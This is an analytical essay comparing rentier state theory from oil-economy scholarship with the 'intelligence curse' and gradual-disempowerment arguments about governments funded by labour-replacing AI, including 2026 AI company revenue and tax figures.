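# Rentier state theory and the intelligence curse: what oil states show about governments funded by AI

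## What rentier state theory says and where it came from

Rentier state theory is a body of work in political science about governments that live on income from abroad, usually from oil, instead of taxes. Political scientists use it to study what happens to citizens when their government no longer needs their money. Scholars of the Middle East first asked this question about oil. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine asked it about artificial intelligence and called the danger they saw the intelligence curse.

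### Economic rent

If a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to extract and sells for 70, the 10 dollars cover wages, equipment and an ordinary return on capital. The other 60 are economic rent, which is income from owning something scarce, above what it takes to bring that thing into use. The owner would still have a reason to pump at a price of 11 dollars, so production doesn't depend on the 60 dollars. *Russia's Dependence on Resources* (2013) applies the same rule to a whole country, subtracting the cost of producing the resource from the revenue from selling it.

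If the price rises to 90 dollars, the rent rises to 80, even though nobody has worked harder or drilled a better well. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, traces this point to Adam Smith, who held that high wages and profits cause high prices, and that high prices cause high rent. Beblawi also notes that rent exists in every economy and that modern economists attach no blame to it. There is an older, mostly moral suspicion of people who live on rent, and the word "rentier", French for a person who lives off property or investments, still carries some of it.

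Nearly all of the price of Middle Eastern oil in the 1980s was rent. Stauffer (1987), in *The Rentier State*, put the share at 95 to 97 per cent of gross receipts for typical low-cost oil, and at 80 to 85 per cent even for high-cost oil. By that measure the barrel above, at 86 per cent, would have been high-cost. Stauffer also pointed out that oil in the ground is a finite stock, so a country that sells it is partly living off its capital. After correcting for this, he found that the usual statistics overstated the national incomes of oil exporters by a factor of between two and five.

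### Mahdavy on Iran

The Carnegie Endowment (2008), a Washington think tank, credits the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy with introducing the concept of the rentier state in 1970. His paper, a work of economic history, examined the pattern and problems of development in rentier states, using Iran as the case. He defined external rent as rent that foreign individuals, companies or governments pay to the people or government of another country, and a rentier state as one that regularly receives substantial amounts of it. Oil was the main source, but a country can also charge foreigners for a pipeline or canal that crosses its territory.

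*The State in Oil Rentier Economies* (Abdulla, 1999) summarises Mahdavy's concept as dependence on external rents that have very little to do with the productive effort of society as a whole. A bad harvest in Iran, or a good year for its weavers, did not change what a refinery in Europe would pay for crude.

Mahdavy treated the years from about 1950 to 1956 as a landmark in the economic history of the Middle East because growth after those years, at least in Iran, had a different structure and came from different sources than growth in the decades before. Oil contracts changed in the same period. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and in 1954, after a coup, its new government agreed to share the profits equally with a consortium of foreign companies. From 1948 to 1968, the oil revenues of Middle Eastern governments rose about twenty-two-fold, from 154 million dollars to 3.4 billion.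 Crude output around the Persian Gulf rose tenfold over the same years, so governments were keeping more of the price as well as selling more oil.

*Rentierism and the Rentier State* (Cardin, 1993) lists Mahdavy among the writers who traced the effects of oil income on the rest of the economy. Governments that wanted to depend less on rent tried to build up industry quickly, and more often than not they built large industrial centres in sectors where the region or the world already had too much capacity. Farming meanwhile declined, because oil income made it cheaper to import food than to grow it and better pay in the cities drew workers off the land.

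The founding paper is mainly about development. Democracy became the central topic later, although Cardin also counts Mahdavy among those who saw rulers distribute part of the rent as jobs, contracts and services to secure support.

### Beblawi's four conditions

The 1970s made the subject much bigger. Saudi oil income alone rose 25 times between 1970 and 1979, according to the Middle East Institute's *A Rentier Social Contract* (2009). Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who then chaired the Export Development Bank of Egypt, was writing in the wake of that boom, and he tried to pin down which features of the new oil economies mattered. He arrived at four conditions:

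1. Rent predominates in the economy. Every economy contains some, so where to draw the line is, he says, a matter for judgement.
2. The rent is external.
3. Only a few people generate it, while the majority distribute it or use it.
4. The government is its principal recipient.

The Arab oil states met all four easily. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenues and 95 per cent or more of their exports. No more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing the oil wealth, which added 60 to 80 per cent to gross domestic product as usually measured. The state received the oil revenue directly.

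Beblawi insists most on the second condition, that the rent come from abroad. He argues that someone inside the country must first produce whatever is paid as internal rent. A landlord may do no work, for example, but his tenant farmers have to grow a crop before he can collect rent. With internal rent, a class of rentiers therefore always comes with a class of producers, and the rent is only a transfer from one to the other. External rent doesn't depend on domestic producers, so if it is large enough, it can sustain a country that has no strong productive sector of its own. A ruler who lives on internal rent still loses money when the people who pay it stop producing. Whether the theory carries over to AI therefore depends a good deal on who would be paying.

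The third condition excludes countries that merely trade a lot. A country may earn most of its income from foreign tourists who come for its beaches, which are a natural resource just as an oilfield is. But tourism on that scale needs hotel staff, cooks, drivers and builders, and Beblawi does not count a country as a rentier state when most of its society helps earn the income.

Beblawi presents the fourth condition as a consequence of the third. If a handful of people control most of a country's wealth, they can use it to take political power. Or the people who already hold political power can take the wealth without major disruption, because so few people stand in the way. Either way, the wealth and the government end up in the same hands. Beblawi gives this argument in a sentence or two and does not test it, and it is probably the weakest step in the definition. It fits oil, which sits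 in one place under a state's legal control, but it fits other external income less well. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, points out that remittances, the money migrant workers send home, reach many households directly, which makes their political effects ambiguous. They seem to help authoritarian governments last, but they can also weaken patrons' control over their clients.

Malik disagrees with the emphasis on external rent too. Governments in the Middle East and North Africa also create rents at home, by granting monopolies and by using trade barriers to shelter favoured firms. He argues that in populous countries with little oil, these rents are an important part of what ties the elite to the regime. This does not refute Beblawi's claim that internal rent cannot sustain an economy without domestic producers. But it means that a government can buy loyalty with rent that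 its own consumers pay through higher prices, as long as they can afford those prices.

Beblawi's definition comes with a claim about psychology. He assumes that a rentier economy creates a rentier mentality, by which he means a break in the link between work and reward. People come to see income as the result of chance or position (being a citizen, holding a licence, knowing a prince) where elsewhere they would see it as the end of a long process of work and risk. His examples are vivid:

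- Foreign companies could sell in the Gulf only through local agents, and foreigners could practise most trades only under the name of a national, the *kafil* or sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds for lending it.
- In Kuwait the government reserved shares in new companies for each citizen. Those who did not want the shares sold their entitlement, so that certificates of citizenship changed hands in a market.
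- Speculators on the Souk al-Manakh, Kuwait's unofficial stock exchange, bought shares with post-dated cheques at premiums of 50 to 200 per cent a year, until the market crashed in 1982. The government then compensated "small" investors, a group that included people with claims of up to 6.75 million dollars.

Beblawi sees the whole society as a pyramid of such positions, with the state at the top and each layer living off the one above. His examples show the incentives people faced, but they are less clear evidence of the mentality he infers from them. If the law forces a foreign firm to take a local agent, becoming one is a sensible career, and people from elsewhere might well do the same in that position. His own account of expatriates also suggests that incentives explain the behavior. Expatriates did much of the productive work in these countries, and their pay still depended on work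 because the privileges that came with the rent hardly extended to foreigners.

### Luciani's allocation and production states

Giacomo Luciani and Beblawi edited *The Rentier State* (1987), an Istituto Affari Internazionali volume that came out of a research project on the Arab world. Luciani's chapter focuses on the government and divides states by how they get their income. A production state taxes its domestic economy, while an allocation state receives its income from abroad and its main task is to distribute it.

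The division rests on how much revenue a government gains when its domestic economy grows. Two hypothetical governments each spend 40 billion dollars a year. The first raises all of it by taxing people and firms at home, while the second gets 36 billion from oil and 4 billion from taxes. If the domestic economy outside oil grows by 1 per cent and tax rates stay the same, the first government gains 400 million dollars and the second gains 40 million. Good schools, honest courts and passable roads all help an economy grow, so the first government gets back ten times as much revenue for providing them. If the second government collected no tax, it would get nothing back.

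Gray, in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, quotes Luciani as arguing that a rentier state needs no real economic policy and that "all it needs is an expenditure policy". On this view, waste and corruption do the government little harm as long as people receive what they have come to expect.

It is harder to say how much external income makes a state an allocation state. One definition that Cardin quotes requires only a "substantial part" of revenue. For his own comparison he used a cut-off of 50 per cent, and he admits that the choice is arbitrary. Any cut-off would be, because in the example above the government's stake in domestic growth shrinks smoothly as the tax share of its budget shrinks. The cut-off also does little to predict a state's politics. Cardin's three cases, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Venezuela, all passed it, but one family stayed in control of Saudi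 Arabia, Iran had a revolution in 1979, and Venezuela, when Cardin was writing, chose its presidents in competitive elections every five years.

Gray thinks Luciani's description probably held for the Gulf from the 1950s to the mid-1980s and then became less and less accurate. The Saudi population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980, oil income per head never returned to its 1970s level, and unemployment reached 15 to 20 per cent or more by the higher estimates. A government in that position needs an economic policy, if only because unemployed young men are a danger to it. Dubai, and later Qatar and Abu Dhabi, used oil money to build up other industries, which is hard to explain if rulers are indifferent to the domestic economy. Gray calls the newer pattern late rentierism, in which the state still avoids democracy but has to respond to what society wants. His account is consistent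 with Luciani's arithmetic but adds a second motive for economic policy, fear of unrest, which does not depend on taxes.

### Two resource curses

Writers on AI often conflate rentier state theory with the "resource curse", a phrase that covers two different claims. The theory and both claims can all be true of the same country, but they explain different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

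The economic resource curse is a claim about growth and poverty. In *Reforming the Rentier State*, Looney gives the standard version, which is that states rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly than states without them. One common explanation is "Dutch disease", in which oil exports push up the value of the currency and draw workers and capital into a few sectors, making the country's other exports too expensive to sell. Badiei and Bina, in *Oil and the Rentier State*, treat this as a separate strand of economics that concerns the same countries. Dutch disease can occur even when the government behaves well. Malik notes that remittances, which go to families rather than governments, can also cause it.

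The political resource curse is the claim that oil wealth makes authoritarian government more likely or helps it last. The claim allows for several mechanisms, and Gray lists three that the political scientist Michael Ross proposed in 2001, in a statistical study that revived the debate. Low taxes and generous spending may keep people quiet. Oil money may pay for police and soldiers. Or oil wealth may hold back social changes, such as wider education, that elsewhere produce demands for democracy. Only the first mechanism is specific to rentier state theory. A ruler who taxes heavily and spends oil money on secret police would be an example of the political resource curse but a poor example of rentier state theory.

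Rentier state theory claims that the source of a government's income affects how it deals with its citizens. The source need not be a natural resource, and foreign aid also counts. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, mentions earlier rentier states that lived on gold or bat guano. Some critics treat the theory and the resource curse as one target. *Oil rent, the Rentier State/Resource Curse Narrative and the GCC Countries* places the theory inside a single resource-curse "construct" and calls the combined story profoundly ahistoric. It argues that economists taught everyone to see resource rent as excessive, when a state that owns oil is only doing what any landlord does in a world market. That may be a fair defence of charging the rent, but it doesn't address how the income affects the state's relations with its citizens.

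The Gulf monarchies grew rich and built new industries without becoming democracies, which fits the theory's political claim better than its economic one. AI could produce the same result on a larger scale. If it did most paid work more cheaply than people, the economy might grow very fast while the government had no need for anyone's taxes. Kuwait fits the political claim less well. Oil supplied over 90 per cent of its government's income in 2008, yet the Carnegie Endowment found lively parliamentary elections there. The emir suspended the parliament in 2024, however.

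Okruhlik argues that Saudi Arabia, which looks like the theory's best case, does not fit it. The ruling family kept power and the country stayed undemocratic, as the political curse would suggest, but oil money did not prevent opposition. When oil income fell in the mid-1980s, the government cut or stopped almost all of its construction projects but kept funding mosques and religious universities, hoping to strengthen its legitimacy. By the early 1990s, a quarter of all university students were enrolled in religious institutions. Those universities became the nucleus of the early opposition to the ruling family, using faxes, computers and libraries that the state had paid for. "Money does not spend itself," Okruhlik writes. She argues that rulers choose who gets the rent, and that these choices affect whether people stay loyal more than the rent itself does.

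## How the intelligence curse argument uses the theory

Rudolf Laine, who publishes essays as L Rudolf L, worked out the core of the argument before it had a name or drew on rentier states. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), he assumed that AI would do nearly every paid task better, faster or more cheaply than people. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which AI companies often define as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) He then gave three reasons why states treat their people well: moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, countries grew rich enough to help the poor without bankrupting themselves, and states gained an incentive to look after people. He thought the last reason was the least appreciated.

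Competition between states gave them a reason to invest in their people. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers, efficient markets, a middle class with money to spend, and enough freedom for science to flourish. Before that, a feudal ruler did better by taking what he could from illiterate peasants and spending it on war. If AI did the work that sustains the economy and the army, a state that wanted to beat its rivals would do best to spend its money on AI. Strikes would no longer hurt it, and people could no longer promise that investing in them would make the country stronger in ten years.

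He thought governments could pay everyone a basic income out of AI wealth, so he wasn't predicting poverty. He calculated that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad, the gift would reach 500,000 dollars for every person on Earth after that wealth had doubled 16 times. If it doubled every three months, that would take four years. He worried instead about a frozen society, in which whoever owned capital when labour-replacing AI arrived kept the advantage permanently. He compared the best case to a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, with AI in place of oil.

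In *The Intelligence Curse*, a January 2025 post, Drago quoted Laine's summary of the essay, named the problem and drew evidence for it from states that live on oil and minerals. He argued that AI resembles coal or oil because developing it takes immense wealth, a few companies and states will control it, and those who live on it won't need people for revenue. He also compared hiring an AI to buying petrol. Drivers don't interview petrol stations or check their references, and a firm that could buy AI of known quality would have little reason to risk hiring a graduate. Only the point about revenue has much to do with rentier states. Wheat is just as easy to buy without references, but growing it doesn't make a country a rentier state.

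Three months later Drago and Laine (2025) reworked both earlier pieces as chapters of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with the same title as the post. They opened with a chapter on companies replacing their staff, starting with the most junior, and added chapters on the social contract and on remedies. They doubted that a basic income would come soon, because governments are short of money and the growth needed to pay for one may not come until there are general-purpose robots. Drago had written in January that rentier states end in abject poverty for everyone outside the elite "in most cases", which the April text softens to "in many cases".

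### The premises

Set out as numbered premises, the April argument runs like this:

1. Powerful actors, meaning states, companies and large bureaucracies, invest in people for only two reasons. People bring in revenue, through taxes or profits, and people affect whether those actors keep power, through votes or credible threats.
2. An actor whose revenue doesn't depend on people loses the first reason.
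3. Labour-replacing AI will give both states and companies revenue that doesn't depend on people.
4. The same AI will replace soldiers and officials, which weakens the second reason.
5. The change will last, because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out.
6. So, unless somebody intervenes, powerful actors will stop investing in people.

Premise 2 comes from Luciani's point in rentier state theory that a government living on oil gains little when its domestic economy grows. Drago and Laine apply this point to schools, roads, courts and support for small businesses. Their main example of the result, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is a poor one. The country has an estimated 24 trillion dollars' worth of untapped minerals, and 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024. But untapped minerals produce no rent, so they can't free a government from relying on taxpayers,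 though mining does supply about a third of the state's revenue. The World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote attributes Congo's crisis to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. The case may illustrate the economic resource curse, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a government stops taxing.

The word "only" makes premise 1 stronger than anything in Laine's December essay, which counted moral change and affluence among the reasons states help people. He expected AI to add to affluence and to affect morals in some complicated way. If those two reasons still matter, a government might keep paying for hospitals after it no longer needs healthy workers. Drago and Laine could reply that states which spend on people will lose out to states which don't, as they do argue about a basic income. The argument would then depend on competition between states being strong enough to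 penalize that spending.

Premise 3 extends the theory from governments to companies. Drago starts with Silicon Valley, where firms have offered free meals by celebrated chefs and done their employees' laundry. Firms did the laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave for a competitor, even though it didn't raise revenue much. Once AI can write the programs, programmers lose their bargaining power and the perks that came with it. This part of the argument hardly needs the comparison with oil, since any cheap substitute for workers would have the same effect on a single firm. Labour-replacing AI is unusual because all firms would be dropping workers at about the same time, so the workers would have nowhere else to go.

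They would also stop being customers. An oil state avoids this problem because its buyers are abroad. Drago and Laine suggest that companies, states and very rich individuals could buy from one another, for purposes such as controlling territory or settling Mars, until much of the economy ran without ordinary consumers. Governments would live mainly on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse is taking hold when revenue in other countries looks more like that of these oil states. This warning sign is incomplete because it tracks where the money comes from and not how the government treats people. Norway would meet it, even though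 Drago and Laine cite Norway as a country that escaped the resource curse.

Premise 4 has no real counterpart in the older theory, because every oil state has had human soldiers, police and clerks. Under premise 5, AI lacks a feature of oil that Drago and Laine think protects citizens. Oil runs out, and renewable energy competes with it, so oil states have a reason to build up other industries and so to educate people. Saudi Arabia's plan to diversify, Vision 2030, coincided with reforms in its treatment of women. Drago and Laine see no such pressure on a state funded by AI. But income from a resource can fall long before the resource runs out, as Saudi Arabia's did in the mid-1980s. A government funded by AI would also lose income if the price of AI services dropped.

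A common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but argue that the state will have no incentive to fund schools and that parents without wages won't be able to. However, parents can still vote, and a government that has to win elections has a reason to fund schools even if they bring in no tax revenue. The argument therefore holds for autocracies, but it holds for democracies only if votes also stop influencing the government. Replacing soldiers with AI makes revolts less threatening but doesn't by itself make elections matter less. Drago and Laine seem to recognize this difference, since they expect autocracies to succumb to the curse and call democracy a likely precondition for escaping it.

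### Rentier states in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Drago's post, says more about how votes could lose their force. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. If AI takes over more and more of the work in all three, people could gradually lose influence over them, even if no AI system or politician seizes power.

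Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an illustration in their chapter on states. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they hold that governments became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. They cite Beblawi and Luciani's volume to show that when this need is weaker, citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the ruler uses resource revenue to keep elites and the army loyal. The paper returns to the comparison when it discusses taxes on AI profits and governments that no longer need people to carry out their core functions. It doesn't examine the records of particular oil states.

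On this account, people hold a government in check through the security forces and the law as well as through taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so a government can't treat them or the communities they come from too badly. People also write the laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to enforce them. AI could replace people in both the security forces and the legal system. Elections might go on as before while politicians asked AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law was, and citizens might need an AI to understand the rules they lived under. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why these things could happen but don't estimate how likely each one is. Still, these possibilities fill a gap in Drago and Laine's argument because they would apply to a democracy.

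Kulveit and colleagues also question the idea of taxing AI companies and paying the money out to everyone, because people would then depend on the government for their income while it no longer depended on them for its own. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A generous oil monarchy looks like the relative kind. The oil comparison stops being useful in the most extreme cases of absolute disempowerment. An oil state still has a ruler who decides how to spend the money and wants to stay in power, but Kulveit and colleagues can imagine states that pursue their own survival with no human group in charge, which rentier state theory doesn't cover.

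### Benefits or neglect

Beblawi and Luciani expected oil rulers to hand out much of the money to their citizens. Drago and Laine borrow the theory's account of the cause but predict that governments funded by AI will neglect their citizens.

Drago quotes a passage in which the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare two conflicting predictions, and the April series keeps the quotation. Writers in the rentier tradition expect co-optation, in which rulers buy acquiescence with jobs, subsidies or services. Economists and political scientists who build formal models of oil politics expect a small elite to keep the money, because it can get rich without a healthy or educated population. Eibl and Hertog note that both outcomes occur, the first in Oman and the second in Equatorial Guinea. All else being equal, they expect a narrow and corrupt ruling circle that provides little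 welfare, and Drago takes this as the default.

Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push autocrats to build welfare states, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that this happened in most of the Gulf monarchies. So the default of neglect didn't hold in much of the region that Beblawi and Luciani were writing about. Drago and Laine give three reasons for not relying on such threats in a world with labour-replacing AI. Rulers would still have an underlying incentive to neglect people. A regime that gave in once could return to repression later. And with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, a state could detect nearly every threat and might have nothing to fear from an armed uprising.

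The argument depends mostly on the surveillance and the drones. If rulers still had something to fear from their people, they would have a reason to pay them off, however little tax those people paid. Premise 2 therefore supports only the claim that a government is free to neglect its citizens, and the argument needs premise 4 to conclude that it does.

Paying people off could also become much cheaper relative to output. Suppose a country spends 20 per cent of its output on welfare, and AI then makes its output ten times larger. It could keep every payment at its old level for 2 per cent of output. Even a ruler who cared nothing for his people might think that worth spending to avoid unrest. Drago and Laine would answer that rival states could put the 2 per cent into better AI and pull ahead. That may be right if the race between states is very close, but states today spend money on many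 things that don't help them compete. Kulveit and colleagues' point about land and energy supports a stronger reply. If those became scarce enough, the old payments would no longer buy the old standard of living, and keeping people comfortable would cost more than 2 per cent.

### A claim about three oil states

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) present the predicted neglect as a fact about existing oil states. *Position*, their paper for a machine learning conference, proposes a token tax, which is a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes, and AI companies already bill by them.) They want governments to pass the tax before losing the incentive to do so, and they use rentier states to show how that incentive could disappear. They write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, yet most of their citizens live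 in abject poverty.

The claim is not true of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income. Averages can hide a lot of poverty, but child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. A country could hardly reach that figure while most of its families lacked food, clean water and basic medicine. The claim is more plausible for Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s. But Venezuela had received oil income for many decades before then, so oil income alone can't explain the collapse.

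Irwin and colleagues name the same countries as Drago, except Norway, and use the same phrase about poverty, but they cite neither him nor Laine. Unlike them, Drago allowed that rentier states occasionally build large safety nets. The token-tax paper later calls Norway a rentier state, though its citizens are among the richest in the world. The paper also uses Norway as one of its models of good tax collection, recommending its practice of taxing oil companies at standard rates when the companies' own reports are unreliable.

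The error does little to weaken the proposal, because a government that loses income tax revenue to automation will need to replace it whether or not Omanis are poor. Irwin and colleagues would apply the tax only to final consumption, exempting AI that businesses buy for use in their own work. This bears on the rentier argument because a government that relied on such a tax would still need consumers with money to spend, giving it a financial interest in its people that a tax on AI companies' profits might not.

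### How close a precursor

Rentier state theory is an acknowledged precursor of the intelligence curse argument. Drago and Laine name rentier states in the first lines of their case and take the word "curse" from the literature on resources. Both arguments start from a similar cause, a government whose income doesn't depend on its people's work, although the intelligence curse adds that nobody needs those people as workers or soldiers either. The predicted outcomes match only in part. Both arguments predict that citizens will lose political voice, meaning the power to change what the government does, but Beblawi and Luciani expected citizens to go on receiving benefits.

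Two other bodies of work each fit better in one respect. The formal models that Eibl and Hertog describe share the cause and also predict neglect, but Drago draws on them only through a quotation and doesn't use their details. Tilly's history comes closer on cause because it covers labour and military service as well as taxes. However, it explains how states came to depend on their people, and Kulveit and colleagues infer from it what happens when that dependence ends. Laine's December essay would pass all three tests, but only because it is an earlier version of the same argument.

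Rentier state theory is probably still the closest precursor to the intelligence curse argument's claim about political voice. The formal models are closer to its claim that people will end up poor. An oil state that keeps its citizens comfortable but powerless is good evidence for Beblawi and Luciani's theory, but it counts against the prediction that governments will neglect their people.

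## Whether AI revenue would reach governments as rent

Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state concern who produces, pays and receives the rent, and require rent to dominate the economy. AI income already fits one of them fairly well, because very few people earn it directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, its revenue per employee was 6.6 million dollars over the previous twelve months, up from 1.4 million a year earlier. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question.

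A company with a small payroll can still depend on many people for its income. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 business customers each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year. Those businesses still employ people and mostly sell to people, so a recession among them would soon cut Anthropic's revenue.

### Rent earned at home

AI income is a much weaker fit for the condition that rent come from abroad. AI companies sell some of their services to foreigners but earn much of their income in their home country. The income earned at home is internal rent, like that of Beblawi's landlord, who needs his tenant farmers to grow a crop.

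If robots replaced the tenant farmers, the landlord would still get his crop and would no longer need the tenants to work. Foreign buyers give an oil state income that keeps coming in whatever its citizens do. Full automation could do the same for a government, even though all the money would come from the domestic economy. Beblawi had no reason to consider this case, since every productive economy he knew of needed workers.

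Unlike Luciani's allocation state, a government that taxed automated firms would still gain revenue whenever its domestic economy grew. It would therefore have a strong financial reason to provide courts, ports and a reliable electricity grid. It would have no such reason to provide schools, because educating children wouldn't make the data centres more productive. Drago and Laine probably claim too much when they include roads and courts among the things a government would stop investing in, because automated firms need both.

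AI revenue would be independent of workers only to the extent that AI replaced them. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models an economy in which machines can do some tasks and assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. As machines get better at their tasks, the remaining human tasks, such as care and oversight, become the bottleneck and stay valuable. AI income would then still depend on people who could refuse to work, so Beblawi's point about internal rent would hold, whereas Drago and Laine's argument holds only if the bottlenecks disappear.

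### Countries that import AI

Most countries would buy AI from foreign companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these buyers with the Middle Eastern governments that once granted foreign oil companies exclusive rights over land, known as concessions. AI companies now market "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models as a way for a country to control its own technology. Yew and colleagues suspect that such deals could leave governments as dependent on foreign companies as the concessions did. They also say the comparison fails in part, because oil companies contracted with a government to get at a resource in its territory, while AI companies offer to bring the resource with them.

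For a rentier state, what matters most is who pays whom. A government that granted an oil concession received rent, but a country that imports AI pays it. If foreign AI displaced that country's workers, its government would lose income and payroll taxes while the profits went abroad. It could tax residents' purchases of AI services, but residents would still need income to buy them. The government might well end up neglecting its people, but it would do so because it was short of money rather than because it didn't need them.

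A country that imports AI could still become a rentier state in a more traditional way. It might charge foreign companies for land and electricity for their data centres, much as Mahdavy's rentier states charged for pipelines and canals. Or countries that host AI companies might share some of their tax revenue with countries that don't. These transfers would fit Beblawi's definition better than any AI revenue the host country collects, since the money would come from abroad, go straight to the government and require almost no local work. Sharing revenue to help people in poorer countries could therefore make those countries' governments less dependent on their people.

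### Competition and reinvestment

Unlike an oilfield, a leading AI model would lose most of its value if its owner left it alone for five years, because competitors would have released better or cheaper ones by then. Some critics of the oil comparison conclude that nobody can live off AI as a rentier, because a company has to spend everything it earns on the next model or lose its customers.

Company accounts from 2026 give this objection some support. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in 11.6 billion dollars and spent 5.6 billion on computing, or about 2.08 dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. In the third quarter this fell to 1.70 dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Revenue that quarter was 16.8 billion, which implies a computing bill of about 9.9 billion, so computing costs grew considerably faster than revenue. OpenAI,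 which makes ChatGPT, has been cutting prices aggressively. It lost 1.09 dollars for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

These figures don't rule out future rent. Investors are paying for the losses because they expect large profits later. If those profits arrive, part of them will compensate investors for the money they put in and the risk they took, and only the rest will be rent. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public finance in the age of AI* that tax authorities find it hard to tell the two apart.

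A common reply to the objection is that competition among AI companies would move the rent to someone else. If ten equally good companies all need a site with cheap power, they will bid against one another until the site's owner gets most of the surplus, which the government could then tax. Korinek and Lockwood's candidates for such scarce inputs include land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and deposits of the rare earths used in computing hardware. They caution that some inputs only look fixed, since exploration may find more rare earths. Chips are probably another example. A shortage can make chip producers very rich for some years, but high prices also give companies a reason to build more factories. Land with a good power supply is more like oil, because it is harder to produce more of it.

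The other reply is that AI companies may gain market power. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Spending on that scale uses up today's profits, but it also keeps out almost all potential competitors. If two or three companies survive, they could stop cutting prices and collect monopoly rents. Korinek and Lockwood think a concentrated AI industry might produce substantial rents this way. At the end of 2026 the leading companies were still competing hard, so the evidence so far fits the objection better than this reply.

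Even if the objection is right, it weakens the intelligence curse argument less than it seems to, because the revenue a government needs doesn't have to be rent. Suppose competition held AI firms to an ordinary return of 5 per cent on 100 trillion dollars' worth of data centres, robots and factories. None of that 5 trillion a year would be rent, yet a 20 per cent tax on it would raise a trillion dollars a year without anyone's labour. The tax could go higher if the income were rent, because in principle a government can take nearly all of a true rent without discouraging production, while a heavy tax on ordinary returns makes people invest less. Competition would therefore limit how much a government could collect from AI, but it wouldn't make the government depend on workers again.

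### Getting hold of the money

Beblawi's remaining condition is that the government be the main recipient of the rent. Private companies receive the income from AI first, as they did with oil until governments took over most of the industry in the 1970s. A government that wants to fund itself from AI would therefore have to tax the companies, own part of them or seize them.

AI companies can resist taxation more easily than oil companies could. The owner of a trained model can run it in another country's data centres or assign the rights to a subsidiary in a tax haven, whereas an oilfield can't be moved to a country with lower taxes. Data centres are hard to move, but a company can threaten to build the next ones elsewhere. Governments also have bargaining power, because they control planning permission and access to the grid and domestic customers. A large, rich country could probably insist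 on a good share of the profits, while a small one might have to offer tax breaks to attract any data centres.

Seizing an AI company would also bring in less than seizing an oilfield, at least for now. The government would get the buildings and the current models, but the researchers who know how to make better models could resign. The company would lose this protection against seizure if AI did most of the research.

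Nayebi calculates how productive AI would have to be to pay for a transfer worth 11 per cent of US output, roughly the cost of a basic income. If the government captured about 15 per cent of the income from AI, machines would have to become 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI on the tasks they can do. If it captured 33 per cent, 3.2 times would be enough. Moving from 33 per cent to full nationalisation would lower the requirement by less, especially if AI was expensive to run or to make safe. By this calculation, a government that collects taxes well could fund itself partly from AI well before one that collects them poorly, even if both countries used the same models. Nayebi counts all capital income from AI as "AI rents", so his results concern AI revenue in general and don't show how much of it would be rent in Beblawi's sense.

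He also finds that breaking up a concentrated AI market can shrink the pool of money available to share, because competition passes some of the profit to customers. A government that relied on AI profits would therefore have a financial reason to protect monopolies it might otherwise want to break up. Nayebi mentions Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models of governments that earn money from investments as well as taxes, but owning shares in a monopoly wouldn't remove that incentive, because the government would still gain from high prices.

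### AI revenue and tax receipts in 2026

AI income is still tiny compared with the budget of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. In fiscal year 2025 the US federal government took in about 5.2 trillion dollars, roughly half of it from individual income taxes, a third from payroll taxes and 9 per cent from the corporate income tax. In OECD countries on average, personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply about a quarter of tax revenue, and taxes on goods and services supply a little under a third. Rich countries still get most of their revenue from taxing what people earn and spend, although some income tax falls on dividends and gains from selling shares rather than on wages.

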